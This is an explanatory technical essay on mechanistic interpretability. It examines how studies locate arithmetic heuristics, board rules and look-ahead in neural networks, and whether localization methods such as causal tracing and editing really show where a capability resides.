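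In Llama3-8B, each whole number up to 1,000 is a single token. The prompt therefore has four tokens, and the model has to produce 158 in one step, at the position of the equals sign.

### From the prompt to the answer

To find the parts that matter, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on a second prompt with a different answer, such as "21 + 17 =", and stored its activations. Then they ran "226 − 68 =", replaced the activation of one MLP or attention head at one position with the stored one, and recorded what happened to the probabilities of 158 and 38:

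$$E=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(38)-P(38)}{P(38)}+\frac{P(158)-P^*(158)}{P^*(158)}\right]$$

Here $P$ is a probability before the patch and $P^*$ is the same probability after it. Suppose the patch raises the probability of 38 from 0.001 to 0.002 and lowers that of 158 from 0.9 to 0.6. The first fraction is 1 and the second is 0.5, so the effect is 0.75. Because the changes are relative, a part can score highly by making a very unlikely answer slightly more likely. The researchers averaged the effect over 100 prompts for each operation, all of which the model answered correctly.

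The parts with large effects suggest the following sequence:

1. The first MLP adds information about each number separately. One of its units responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers that end in 8, such as 68.
2. Three attention heads copy information to the equals sign. One copies it from 226, one from the minus sign and one from 68.
3. The MLPs from layer 16 onwards combine this information and raise the score of 158.

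A simple classifier trained on the model's activations could reliably predict the answer only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 onwards, which supports the third step.

These parts make up the circuit that scored 0.96 for faithfulness. The formula is

$$F(c)=\frac{NL(c)-NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M)-NL(\varnothing)}$$

where $NL$ is the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any token. $M$ is the intact model, $c$ is the model with everything outside the circuit set to its average activation, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every part set to its average. Subtraction scored 0.98 with six attention heads, while multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 0.90.

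A faithfulness of 0.96 doesn't mean the circuit solves 96% of problems. Suppose that with everything ablated, the correct answer scores 10 and the top token scores 20, so $NL(\varnothing)$ is 0.5. With only the circuit working, the correct answer scores 24.5 and another number scores 25, so $NL(c)$ is 0.98. Faithfulness is then (0.98 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.96, but the model gives the wrong answer.

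The averages also came from arithmetic prompts, so the ablated parts could still supply anything that all arithmetic prompts have in common, such as a general preference for numbers over words. The test therefore mainly identifies the parts that distinguish one arithmetic problem from another.

### What a single unit contributes

Nikankin and colleagues then patched the units of the later MLPs one at a time, and few had much effect. A circuit with 200 units in each of the 16 later layers, or about 1.5% of each layer, was still highly faithful.

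Each of these units responds to an input pattern and promotes a set of answers. The researchers found the patterns by recording each unit's activity for every pair of numbers from 0 to 300. They found the promoted answers by converting the unit's output weights directly into token scores.

| Unit | Active when | Numbers it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 24, unit 12439 | the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180 | those between 150 and 180 |
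| Layer 29, unit 1647 | the result of a subtraction is divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288 and others |
| Layer 30, unit 8806 | the two numbers in a subtraction are equal | 0 above all |
| Layer 16, unit 10226 | the numbers in an addition are below 100 | 922, 169, 322 and others |

On "226 − 68 =", the first unit should be active and the next two should not. The first three are direct heuristics, because they respond to both numbers and promote answers that fit. The last is an indirect heuristic, because it responds to the size of a single number. Two numbers below 100 can't add up to 922 or 322, so its output is probably useful mainly to units in later layers.

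No single direct heuristic has to determine the answer. Suppose one unit promotes results from 150 to 180, another promotes results that end in 8, and a third promotes results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two overlap at 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 also fits the third, so 158 gets the most support.

The important units differ between operations, but probably by less than Nikankin and colleagues report. They describe 45% of the units as unique to each operation, but their appendix gives the average overlap between two operations as 54%, calculated as the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of 3,200 units with this overlap share about 2,240 units, or 70% of each set, so on average no more than about 30% can be unique to one operation. The 45% figure seems to be what remains after subtracting the overlap from 100%.

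If subtraction is typical, a developer who deleted all 3,200 of its units would also delete about 70% of the important units for addition.

### Sorting the units into types

By inspecting activity patterns, the researchers defined five types of heuristic:

- Range: a number or the result lies in an interval.
- Modulo: it leaves a given remainder after division.
- Pattern: it has certain digits in certain places.
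- Identical operands: the two numbers are equal.
- Multi-result: the unit promotes two to four unrelated answers, a type they defined only for division.

An algorithm then compared each unit with each heuristic. If a heuristic applied to 1,000 problems, the algorithm took the 1,000 problems on which the unit was most active and counted how many of them the heuristic applied to. For direct heuristics, it also considered how strongly the unit promoted the correct answer. The algorithm assigned a unit to a heuristic if they matched by at least 60%, and one unit could match several heuristics. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 units matched at least one heuristic.

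That percentage depends on the threshold, and a match is stronger evidence for some heuristics than for others. Half of all numbers are even, so a unit unrelated to evenness would match the heuristic "the first number is even" on about half of its problems, close to the 60% threshold. For a heuristic that applies to one problem in 50, a 60% match by chance is practically impossible. The researchers had no independent record of which units implement which heuristics, so they chose the threshold by estimating the number of false matches by hand.

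### Removing heuristics

Classification alone doesn't show that the model uses these heuristics, so Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments. In the first, they set all units of one heuristic to zero and tested the model on 200 problems it had previously answered correctly, 100 to which the heuristic applied and 100 to which it did not.

Removing a heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems generally fell less. The model still solved about two-thirds of the problems the heuristic applied to, partly because many units don't respond to every problem their heuristic covers. Each problem also draws on several heuristics, so the remaining ones can often still produce the right answer.

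The second experiment removed several heuristics at once. For each problem, the researchers identified the heuristics that applied and switched off the units that best matched them. For "226 − 68 =", these would include units for even first numbers and units for results between 150 and 180. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of units whose heuristics did not apply.

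They repeated this test on versions of Pythia-6.9B saved during training, from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to step 143,000. Removing 25 units per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. At each stage, the heuristics that survived to the end of training accounted on average for 79% of the total contribution from all heuristics. The population therefore seems to have grown gradually rather than replacing an earlier method.

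Pythia-6.9B is a poor model for studying subtraction. At the end of training, it answered only 4% of subtractions correctly, compared with 96% for Llama3-8B. The test used only problems the model could solve, so the subtraction results come from a small and perhaps unusual set of problems.

The 25 units per layer also differed from problem to problem. Switching off the units chosen for "226 − 68 =" might leave the model able to compute "91 − 40 =", which involves other ranges and digits. The experiment shows that a researcher can predict which units a given answer depends on, but it does not identify one small set of units whose removal would stop all subtraction.

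### Why the model still makes mistakes

Llama3-8B gets 84% of multiplications right and between 92% and 97% of problems in the other three operations. An algorithm that worked through the digits correctly would not make these errors. Nikankin and colleagues considered whether the model fails because some problems have too few heuristics or because the heuristics are present but too weak. They compared 50 problems the model solved with 50 it got wrong.

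The problems the model got wrong had more applicable units on average, which counts against the first explanation. To test the second, the researchers added up how much all the heuristic units raised the score of the correct answer. The total was lower when the model was wrong, so they conclude that mistakes come mainly from weak support for the right answer. But the difference was small, and the total doesn't include how much the units raised the score of the wrong answer the model chose.

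### Board patterns in Othello-GPT

In the same year, researchers looked for a similar mechanism in Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters, trained on random games to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and one the player already has on the board. The model receives only the list of moves, but earlier research had shown that its activations represent the state of the board and that changing this representation changes its predictions.

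The 2024 project found units that detect the line patterns that make a move legal. There are 1,036 of these patterns, and 610 units each detected a group of them with an F1 score above 0.99 across 60,000 board positions. A unit scores 1 only if it is active on every board that contains one of its patterns and on no other board. In layers 4 to 6, units devoted to a single move detected 75.2% of all patterns with a score above 0.99.

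Switching these units off in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average, while the probability of other moves changed by only 0.03%. In the last layer, removing similar units raised the probability of their move by 15% on average, an opposite effect that looking only at what activates the units would not reveal.

The model also seems to use rules that are often wrong. One is roughly that if a player has just moved to A4 and there are pieces on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to that player. This rule fails if the piece on B4 was already the player's. Later layers usually correct the error.

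The researchers' best guess was that Othello-GPT uses only a collection of independent heuristics, but they could not rule out that it had also learned a single short algorithm. Local rules are weak evidence against an algorithm, because an algorithm running in parallel can look like a set of local rules. For example, a short program could check each square in turn for a legal move. If a network made all those checks at once, it would have many units that each respond to one part of the board. Othello-GPT has to shorten its computation in some way like this, because it has only eight layers and updating the board move by move could take 60 steps.

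In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), a team that included two members of the 2024 project, tested how much of the model such rules can explain. For each unit, they trained a decision tree to predict its activity from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 units. The other units may take part in more distributed computations, or their rules may need more than four questions.

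The causal evidence is also mixed. For each square, the researchers chose two lines that could make a move there legal. They switched off the units that respond to the first line, then tested the model on boards with only the first line and on boards with only the second. These are the results for the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, where the method worked best:

| Effect on the legal move | Boards with the first line | Boards with the second line |
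|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |

The units matter more for the line they respond to, by a factor of two or ten depending on the measure. But in almost two-thirds of cases the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so the model evidently has other ways to recognise it. Singh and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and also cite a 2025 post by Jim Maar that identified global circuits for tracking which pieces change owner from one move to the next. These circuits don't follow local rules, so a list of rule-like units would leave out part of how the model maintains its board.

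### Later work on arithmetic

Follow-up studies of arithmetic have mostly used models released in 2024 or earlier, so they provide little direct evidence about the strongest models of 2026. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) comes closest to a replication. It looked for heuristic units in Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models, using sums written in symbols, as Python code and as word problems.

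Many of the most important units were the same in all three formats. Within the later MLPs, these shared units were nearly sufficient for addition and subtraction, and removing them did far more damage than removing the same number of random units. All attention heads and earlier MLPs stayed on in these tests, so the result applies only to the last stage of the computation.

Naganna and colleagues also took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another. When they copied the activity of about 50 shared units per layer from the successful run into the failed one, the model gave the right answer to more than 97% of additions and subtractions. This is good evidence that these units deliver the answer. But the copied activity came from a run that had already found the answer, so the original failure could have started earlier in the model, for example in how it read the word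 problem.

The heuristics varied more across formats than the set of units did. For subtraction, 23.5% of the shared units fell into exactly the same families of heuristic in all three formats, compared with 53.9% for addition. These classifications still agreed much more than they would by chance, but an auditor who described what a unit does from symbolic subtractions alone would often have to revise the description after testing word problems.

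In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) accept that the heuristics exist but suggest that they belong to a more orderly mechanism, with separate groups of units for the hundreds, tens and ones digits. They tested this by copying activity between problems. The model correctly answers "347 + 231 =" with 578 and "261 + 512 =" with 773. Copying only the ones-digit units' activity from the second problem into the first should change the first answer from 578 to 573.

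In Llama 3 8B, this kind of swap produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of additions for the ones digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The other digits seldom changed, which supports the idea of separate groups, but a group often did not fully control its own digit.

On this account, a unit for even results is part of the ones-digit group, and a unit for results between 900 and 999 is part of the hundreds-digit group. Baeumel and colleagues found examples of both, but describe this part of their work as preliminary. Their main experiments excluded problems with carrying. In a separate test on addition, swaps in the ones digit that should have caused a carry usually left the tens digit unchanged, so other parts of the model probably handle carrying. The digit groups alone would not explain how the model solves "226 − 68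 =", which requires borrowing twice.

The size of the population also depends heavily on how researchers select it. Baeumel and colleagues ranked units by how well their activity distinguished digit problems such as 7 + 1 and 4 + 3, whereas Nikankin and colleagues ranked them in 2024 by their effect on the answer. In Llama 3 8B, Baeumel and colleagues' digit groups for addition contained on average 60.3% of the units in a layer, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. Among the top 100 units per layer for each digit, addition and subtraction shared only 9 to 20%, compared with the roughly 70% implied by the 2024 study. Depending on the ranking, an auditor could therefore describe subtraction as using mostly different units from addition or mostly the same ones.

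*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that identified a much smaller set of 28 units in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. These units add numbers and also help with questions about hours, months and weekdays. The study first learned which subspaces carry the result, then kept the units that write most directly into them. A method that uses less compute, estimating each unit's effect on the answer from gradients, ranked only 17 of the 28 among its top 40 units for ordinary addition.

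Other researchers describe addition in terms of a few larger mechanisms. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that one pathway in Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the sum and another finds its last digit. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes a single geometric procedure instead.

Small sets of important units also exist outside arithmetic, though they aren't necessarily heuristics. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 MLP units are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. When a model was asked for the capital of the state containing a given city, small groups of units represented the intermediate steps, such as going from the city to the state. Those groups look more like stages in a procedure than like independent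 rules that each add support for an answer.

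## When does a population of heuristics count as one module?

To call the heuristics for subtraction one module, an auditor has to say which units belong to it and how much of the work they do together. A population definition needs four parts:

- a role, meaning a set of problems and a measure of success, such as accuracy on all subtractions between whole numbers up to 300
- a rule for membership, which gives each unit a score and sets a threshold
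- the contribution of each member to the answer on a given problem
- the share of the role that the members explain together

Nikankin and colleagues measured a version of each for arithmetic, without combining them into a definition of a module. From the units with the largest effects on the answer, they selected those that matched a heuristic. Their membership score for unit $i$ amounts to

$$m_i=\max_H\frac{|T_{i,H}\cap H|}{|H|}$$

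where $H$ is the set of problems to which a heuristic applies, and $T_{i,H}$ is an equally large set of problems on which the unit is most active. A unit belongs if $m_i$ is at least 0.6. Its contribution on problem $x$, whose right answer is $r$, is

$$c_i(x)=a_i(x)\,w_i(r)$$

Here $a_i(x)$ is the unit's activity and $w_i(r)$ is how much its output weights raise the score of $r$. For a population $P$ within the later MLPs, the share is

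$$S(P)=\frac{A(P)-A(\varnothing)}{A(M)-A(\varnothing)}$$

where $A(M)$ is the success of the intact model, $A(P)$ is its success when every other unit in those MLPs is ablated, and $A(\varnothing)$ is its success when the members are ablated too. This is the faithfulness formula with a stricter baseline. Nikankin and colleagues' baseline also ablates the attention heads, so their score gives the units some credit for work that the heads do.

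Membership is a matter of degree, since a unit that scores 0.59 hardly differs from one that scores 0.61. At a threshold of 0.6, about 2,900 of the 3,200 important units for each operation belong to the population. An auditor should repeat the count at other thresholds and give a margin of error for each result. For example, if the model still solves 66 of 100 test problems after an ablation, the 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points.

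### A voting model

A population of heuristics can be necessary even when none of its members is. In an invented example, twelve heuristics each add 1 to the right answer's score, and a rival answer scores 7. Removing a type of heuristic with three members leaves the right answer ahead, 9 to 7. Removing six heuristics leaves it behind, 6 to 7, and the model gets the problem wrong.

An auditor who removed the members one at a time and checked only the answers would conclude that none of them mattered. The scores are more informative, because each removal cuts the right answer's lead from 5 to 4.

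If 55% of the members also serve other operations, removing six members will take out about three that the model uses elsewhere. Nikankin and colleagues' data imply an overlap of roughly 70%, which would raise that number to about four.

A real heuristic can also raise the score of a wrong answer. If the right answer is 158 and its closest rival is 156, a unit that promotes even results may raise both scores equally, so removing it won't change the gap between them. An auditor should therefore measure how much each heuristic raises the right answer's score relative to the scores of its closest rivals.

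### Isn't the whole network a module too?

The whole network also performs subtraction, and its share of that role is 1 by definition. Without further conditions, it would count as the subtraction module under the population definition. Four conditions together would prevent this.

First, the population must be small, and each member must contribute something. Nikankin and colleagues' population is small, with about 1.5% of the units in each later layer. But the auditor shouldn't insist on the smallest sufficient set, because a search for it can miss spare members, just as a weight mask can miss a second copy of a function. In the voting model, any eight of the twelve members are enough to beat the rival, and there are 495 ways to choose eight. With 20 members, an auditor could remove a sufficient set of eight and still leave 12 votes against the rival's 7.

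The population must also explain more than random populations of equal size from the same layers. If it were no different from a random population, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of beating all 99 random ones. Most units have little effect on arithmetic, so this test is easy to pass. A stricter test draws the random populations from units that also have large effects. Nikankin and colleagues did something similar when they compared heuristics that applied to a problem with heuristics that did not.

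Selectivity is harder to satisfy. The whole network fails this condition because removing it destroys every ability, and the subtraction population also does poorly if it shares most of its members with addition. The auditor could widen the role to arithmetic in general, but would then need evidence that abilities outside arithmetic survive when the whole population is removed.

The last condition is prediction on unseen inputs. It prevents an auditor from choosing members to fit the problems later used to test them. Nikankin and colleagues seem to have taken their ablation problems from the same range of numbers they used to classify the units. It would be better to classify the units on part of that range and predict which ones matter on the rest, or on larger numbers. Naganna and colleagues went some way towards this when they found that many units important for symbolic problems also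 matter for code and word problems.

The evidence for counting the arithmetic population as one module is therefore good on size and on comparison with random units, and partial on prediction. It is weak on selectivity, at least if the module's role is a single operation.

### Who chooses the categories?

Nikankin and colleagues chose by hand which patterns count as heuristics, and they list this as a limitation of their work. They also chose which versions of each type to test. For instance, a unit that responds to numbers from 105 to 205 would count as a heuristic for 100 to 200, because that was the nearest range on their list.

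The list was also long. The modulo type alone has 83 combinations of divisor and remainder. Each can apply to the first number, the second number or the result, which gives 249 rules. A high match rate therefore partly reflects how many rules were available to match.

This affects the description of the population's members more than the claim that the population exists. The researchers had already selected the 3,200 units by their effect on the answer, without using the categories. The ablations show that the categories predict some of the damage, but other categories might predict it equally well. An auditor could sort the same units by several systems, including one produced automatically, and compare how well each predicts the damage on new problems.

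An alternative system describes units by waves rather than by ranges and remainders. If it works better, the apparent heuristics may be parts of a simpler algorithm.

### Addition as a sum of waves

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) further trained GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7% of new problems right. They then used Fourier analysis to break down the scores it gave to possible answers into waves of different lengths.

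A wave with a period of 2 rises on every second number, so it can separate even answers from odd ones. Waves with periods of 5 and 10 help fix the last digit, while longer waves indicate the rough size of the answer. A simplified version of the score for a candidate answer $n$ to the sum $a+b$ is

$$s(n)=\sum_T\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi\,(n-a-b)}{T}\right)$$

For 15 + 93, with four periods of equal strength, this gives:

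| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 109 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 110 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 118 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The short waves can't distinguish 108 from 118, but the long wave favours 108. The long wave alone would barely separate 108 from 109.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by filtering waves out of the model's layers. Removing the long waves from the MLPs cut accuracy to 36%, and the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 while still getting the last digit right. Removing the short waves from the attention layers cut accuracy to 78%, with errors smaller than 6. Removing long waves from attention or short waves from the MLPs left accuracy at 98% or higher. These results are good evidence that the model handles rough size and exact digits differently.

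But they don't establish a single algorithm. A unit for results between 150 and 180 also gives the rough size, and one for even results also helps with the last digit. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* treats the waves as part of a larger bag of heuristics, and *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) also lists Zhou and colleagues' findings as evidence for heuristics.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* makes the stronger claim that language models add by combining angles. Two of its three models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, are also in Nikankin and colleagues' study, so the disagreement is not simply about different models. It describes a number $a$ as a point on a helix:

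$$h(a)=C\,\big[a,\ \cos(2\pi a/T),\ \sin(2\pi a/T),\ \ldots\big]^\top,\qquad T=2,5,10,100$$

The table $C$ converts these nine values into the model's activations. For each period, the number has a position on a circle. With a period of 10, each step is 36°, so 15 is at 180° and 93 is at 108°. The angles add up to 288°, which is the position of 8, the last digit of 15 + 93 = 108. This is the "Clock" algorithm, first found in small transformers trained on modular addition, where the count returns to 0 after reaching a fixed number. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why a network would use several circles. On one circle, the neighbours of the right answer also score highly, but circles with different periods tend to give high scores to different neighbours.

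For addition in GPT-J, replacing a number's activations with the fitted helix restored 86% as much of the right answer's score as copying in the real activations. For subtractions of the form $a-23$, the figure was 95%. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

The evidence for the adding step is weaker. The algorithm would need to use identities such as

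$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

but the researchers could not find where the model does this. They also accept that Clock may be one of several methods working together. The helix for the sum mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

### Waves that do no work

Waves can also appear in a model that makes little use of them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who include all four researchers behind the 2024 Fourier study, trained a transformer and an LSTM on the same text and examined how each represented the numbers from 0 to 999. Both showed peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10, and the LSTM's peak at period 10 was larger. Yet a simple classifier could read the last digit from the transformer's representation with a score of 85, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, but did no better than chance on the LSTM's. A count of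 how often each number occurs in the training text showed the same peaks.

An example adapted from their proof shows how this can happen. Suppose each two-digit number sits on a line at its last digit plus $B$ times its tens digit. Numbers ending in 8 are on average 1 further along than numbers ending in 7, whatever $B$ is, and the peak at period 10 depends only on these averages. If $B$ is 0.01, the last digits form separate clusters, but if $B$ is 5, 18 and 23 land on the same point, so position no longer determines the last digit.

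A Fourier peak is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned an algorithm. Zhou and colleagues' filtering experiments are better evidence, because they show that the waves affect the answers.

### When the votes form an algorithm

A population of simple units and a clean algorithm can be the same thing. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a small network with 512 hidden units to add numbers modulo 23. Each unit learned a wave of a single frequency, with its own phase, meaning the point where the wave starts. A unit's support for candidate $j$ on the sum $x+y$ is proportional to

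$$\cos^2\!\left(\tfrac{\omega(x-y)}{2}\right)\Big[\cos\omega(x+y-j)+2\cos(\omega j+2\phi)+\cos\big(\omega(x+y+j)+4\phi\big)\Big]$$

where $\omega$ is set by the unit's frequency and $\phi$ is its phase. The first term in the square brackets peaks at the right answer. The other two are errors that depend on the phase. If units of the same frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle, the errors cancel when the network adds up the votes. In the ideal case, three units with equal strength and phases of 0°, 60° and 120° are enough.

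He and colleagues prove that a balanced population covering all 11 frequencies scores each candidate in proportion to

$$-1+\frac{p}{2}\,[\,j=x+y\,]+\frac{p}{4}\,\big([\,j=2x\,]+[\,j=2y\,]\big)$$

Here $p$ is 23, each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and all sums are modulo 23. For 3 + 5, the right answer scores 10.5, the false candidates 6 and 10 each score 4.75, and all other numbers score −1. The proof assumes that units square their input instead of using ReLU, but the trained network's accuracy stayed at 100% when the researchers replaced ReLU with squaring.

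This population has an exact rule for membership and an exact contribution for each member, but its members depend on one another in a way that the twelve voters do not. If the network had only three units for a frequency, removing one would take away its vote and leave the errors of the other two uncancelled.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which was not designed as a test case for interpretability. They turned off the engine's external search, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass. The network could do this by using rules about the current board or by considering future moves.

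They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered the stronger network's choice of move but had little effect on the weaker network's choice. They then copied the activations for one square from the changed board into a run on the original board.

The important square was often the one where a piece would land on the third move, counting each player's moves separately. Copying its activations in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares, excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average. One attention head often carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. A probe predicted the third move's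 landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the network had random weights.

These results suggest that the network considers future moves in difficult positions. They don't show that it compares several lines of play, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim to know the full mechanism. The network might also have memorised patterns several moves long. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece, and the results were weaker in the other puzzles. The researchers think some of the parts they found may specialise in sacrifices.

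The attention heads that seem to compute the consequences of future moves probably have simpler uses too. Look-ahead and heuristics could therefore share parts, and an auditor who finds one should still look for the other.

### Telling the two readings apart

A population of units can meet all four conditions whether its members are separate heuristics or fragments of an algorithm, but which they are affects what a developer should try to edit. If GPT-J adds using a helical representation of numbers, a few directions in its activations may matter more than any list of units. Removing the helix directions from a number's activations did about as much damage to addition as removing the activations entirely.

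One test is how a unit behaves outside its supposed range. A unit that follows a single wave of period 100 and is active on results from 150 to 180 should also be active on results from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280. Among subtractions of numbers up to 300, only a third of the problems in these three bands have results from 150 to 180. If the activity and output of Nikankin and colleagues' unit for that range both followed such a wave, the unit would fall well short of the 60% match. Several waves combined could still produce a single band, so this result rules out only the simplest version of the wave account.

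The members' errors provide another test. If 12 units each add an independent error of about 1 to a wrong answer's score, the total will typically be about 3.5. In an organised population like He and colleagues', the total should be close to zero. When computing $a+b$, their network also gives extra support to $2a$ and $2b$, and there is no obvious reason to expect this from a bag of unrelated rules. An auditor could check whether a model's wrong answers fall on $2a$ or $2b$ unusually often, though other algorithms for addition may not share this weakness.

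The most direct evidence would be to find the step that combines the two numbers, replace it with a formula, and see whether the model still answers correctly. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* comes closest. It replaced the inputs of 4,587 important units in GPT-J with fitted waves and kept about 75% of the performance that the real inputs gave. But each unit had its own fit with 27 adjustable numbers, about 124,000 in total. This shows that waves describe the units fairly well, but leaves open whether one short procedure coordinates them.

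The answer may also differ between models. When Fu and colleagues trained models from scratch on addition, those that split numbers into several tokens learned circular representations, but the result for those that used a single token per number depended on the training method. Llama3-8B reads numbers up to 1,000 as single tokens, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

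## Which definition can support the claim that a capability has been located?

An auditor may want to write "subtraction is located in S", where S is some part of the model. The sentence means something different under each definition, so different results would refute it:

| Definition | What the sentence means | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-based | The weights or components in S are sufficient and necessary for subtraction, and selective to it | S can't subtract alone, the model still subtracts without S, or other tasks fail too |
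| Feature-based | The activity of the units or directions in S determines which answer the model gives | Copying activity into S from another subtraction leaves the answer unchanged |
| Population | The units that meet a membership rule together account for a stated share of the model's success | Other influential units account for as much, or the rule fails to predict which units matter on new problems |

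Copying in activity from another problem can expose a mistake that ablation with zeros misses. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) had the small model Qwen3-0.6B answer questions about capitals by choosing between two lettered options. Setting 12 selected units to zero cut the gap between the scores of the right and wrong letters by 27%, while zeroing 12 random units had practically no effect. The selected units mattered on new questions too. But copying in their activity from other capital questions hardly changed the gap, because their activity was nearly the same on every question. The model relies on this constant signal, but nothing suggests that the units hold information about a particular capital such as Paris.

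Nikankin and colleagues selected their arithmetic units by copying in activity from other problems, so their population is less open to this objection.

### Scoring a method without an answer key

To test whether a localisation method selects the right weights, researchers need to know which weights are right. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is circular to take the correct answer from an attribution method, which estimates how much each weight contributes to an output, because the score then measures only how far the two methods agree.

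Suppose two methods each select 1,000 weights, and 800 are the same. They may agree because both are mostly right, or because both favour large weights, whatever those weights do. In the second case, a third method that found the correct weights might get a very low score for overlap with the other two.

Attribution methods may also select parts that aren't specific to the knowledge in question. Boglioni and colleagues cite 2024 work by Chang, Thomason and Jia in which such methods selected largely the same units for different memorised texts.

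### Do edits work where the fact is?

Another way to check a location is to edit it. If changing S makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, S looks like the place where the model stored the tower's location. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, completed correctly. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing:

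1. Run the prompt and store the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the subject's name, so that the model loses the right answer.
3. During the noisy run, restore the stored outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers and see how much of the right answer's probability returns.

The tracing effect is

$$E=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{original}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

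In one example, noise reduced the probability of the right answer from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.5, the effect would be 0.54.

They then used an editing method called ROME, which changes one MLP weight matrix to make the model give a chosen false answer. If tracing finds where a fact is, edits should work best in layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

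This test left little variation for tracing to explain, because ROME achieved more than 96% of the maximum possible change in every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last. Their experiments with other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact, are more convincing. In these, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite the noise, which closely resembles the tracing procedure.

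The researchers suggested that causal tracing indicates where a running model carries information about a fact, whereas editing indicates where a change can override that information. They did not conclude that causal tracing was wrong.

Later results are mixed. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that localisation methods are not all equal, and that edits hold up better when they target the parts of a model that look up facts. Boglioni and colleagues report that Hwiyeong Lee and others extended the negative finding to unlearning in 2025.

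Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, raised a more basic doubt about whether a successful edit shows where a capability is located. They repeated an earlier experiment that made Alpaca-7B more truthful by adding a direction to the activity of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen because their activity best separated true answers from false ones. The same edit worked much worse at 16 random heads. That difference may not show that truthfulness was in the chosen heads, because the method computed both the choice of heads and the edit from the same activations, so the edit was likely to suit those heads. When Wang and Veitch instead trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the chosen one. For five of 24 heads picked at random, training an edit at that head alone matched training across all the attention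 layers.

A trained edit can make part of a model do something it did not do before, just as a trained mask can make random weights perform a task. The edits also weren't completely local, because each one acted through the chosen heads but its strength could depend on every head in the same layer. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against inferring a location from a successful edit, but not against ablation, which tests what the intact model relies on.

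### Planting facts in known weights

In July 2026, Boglioni and colleagues avoided the circularity by choosing where a model would store certain facts. Their testbed, LACUNA, uses two open models, OLMo-2 1B and OLMo-3 7B, and 1,200 invented people with details such as email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driving licence numbers.

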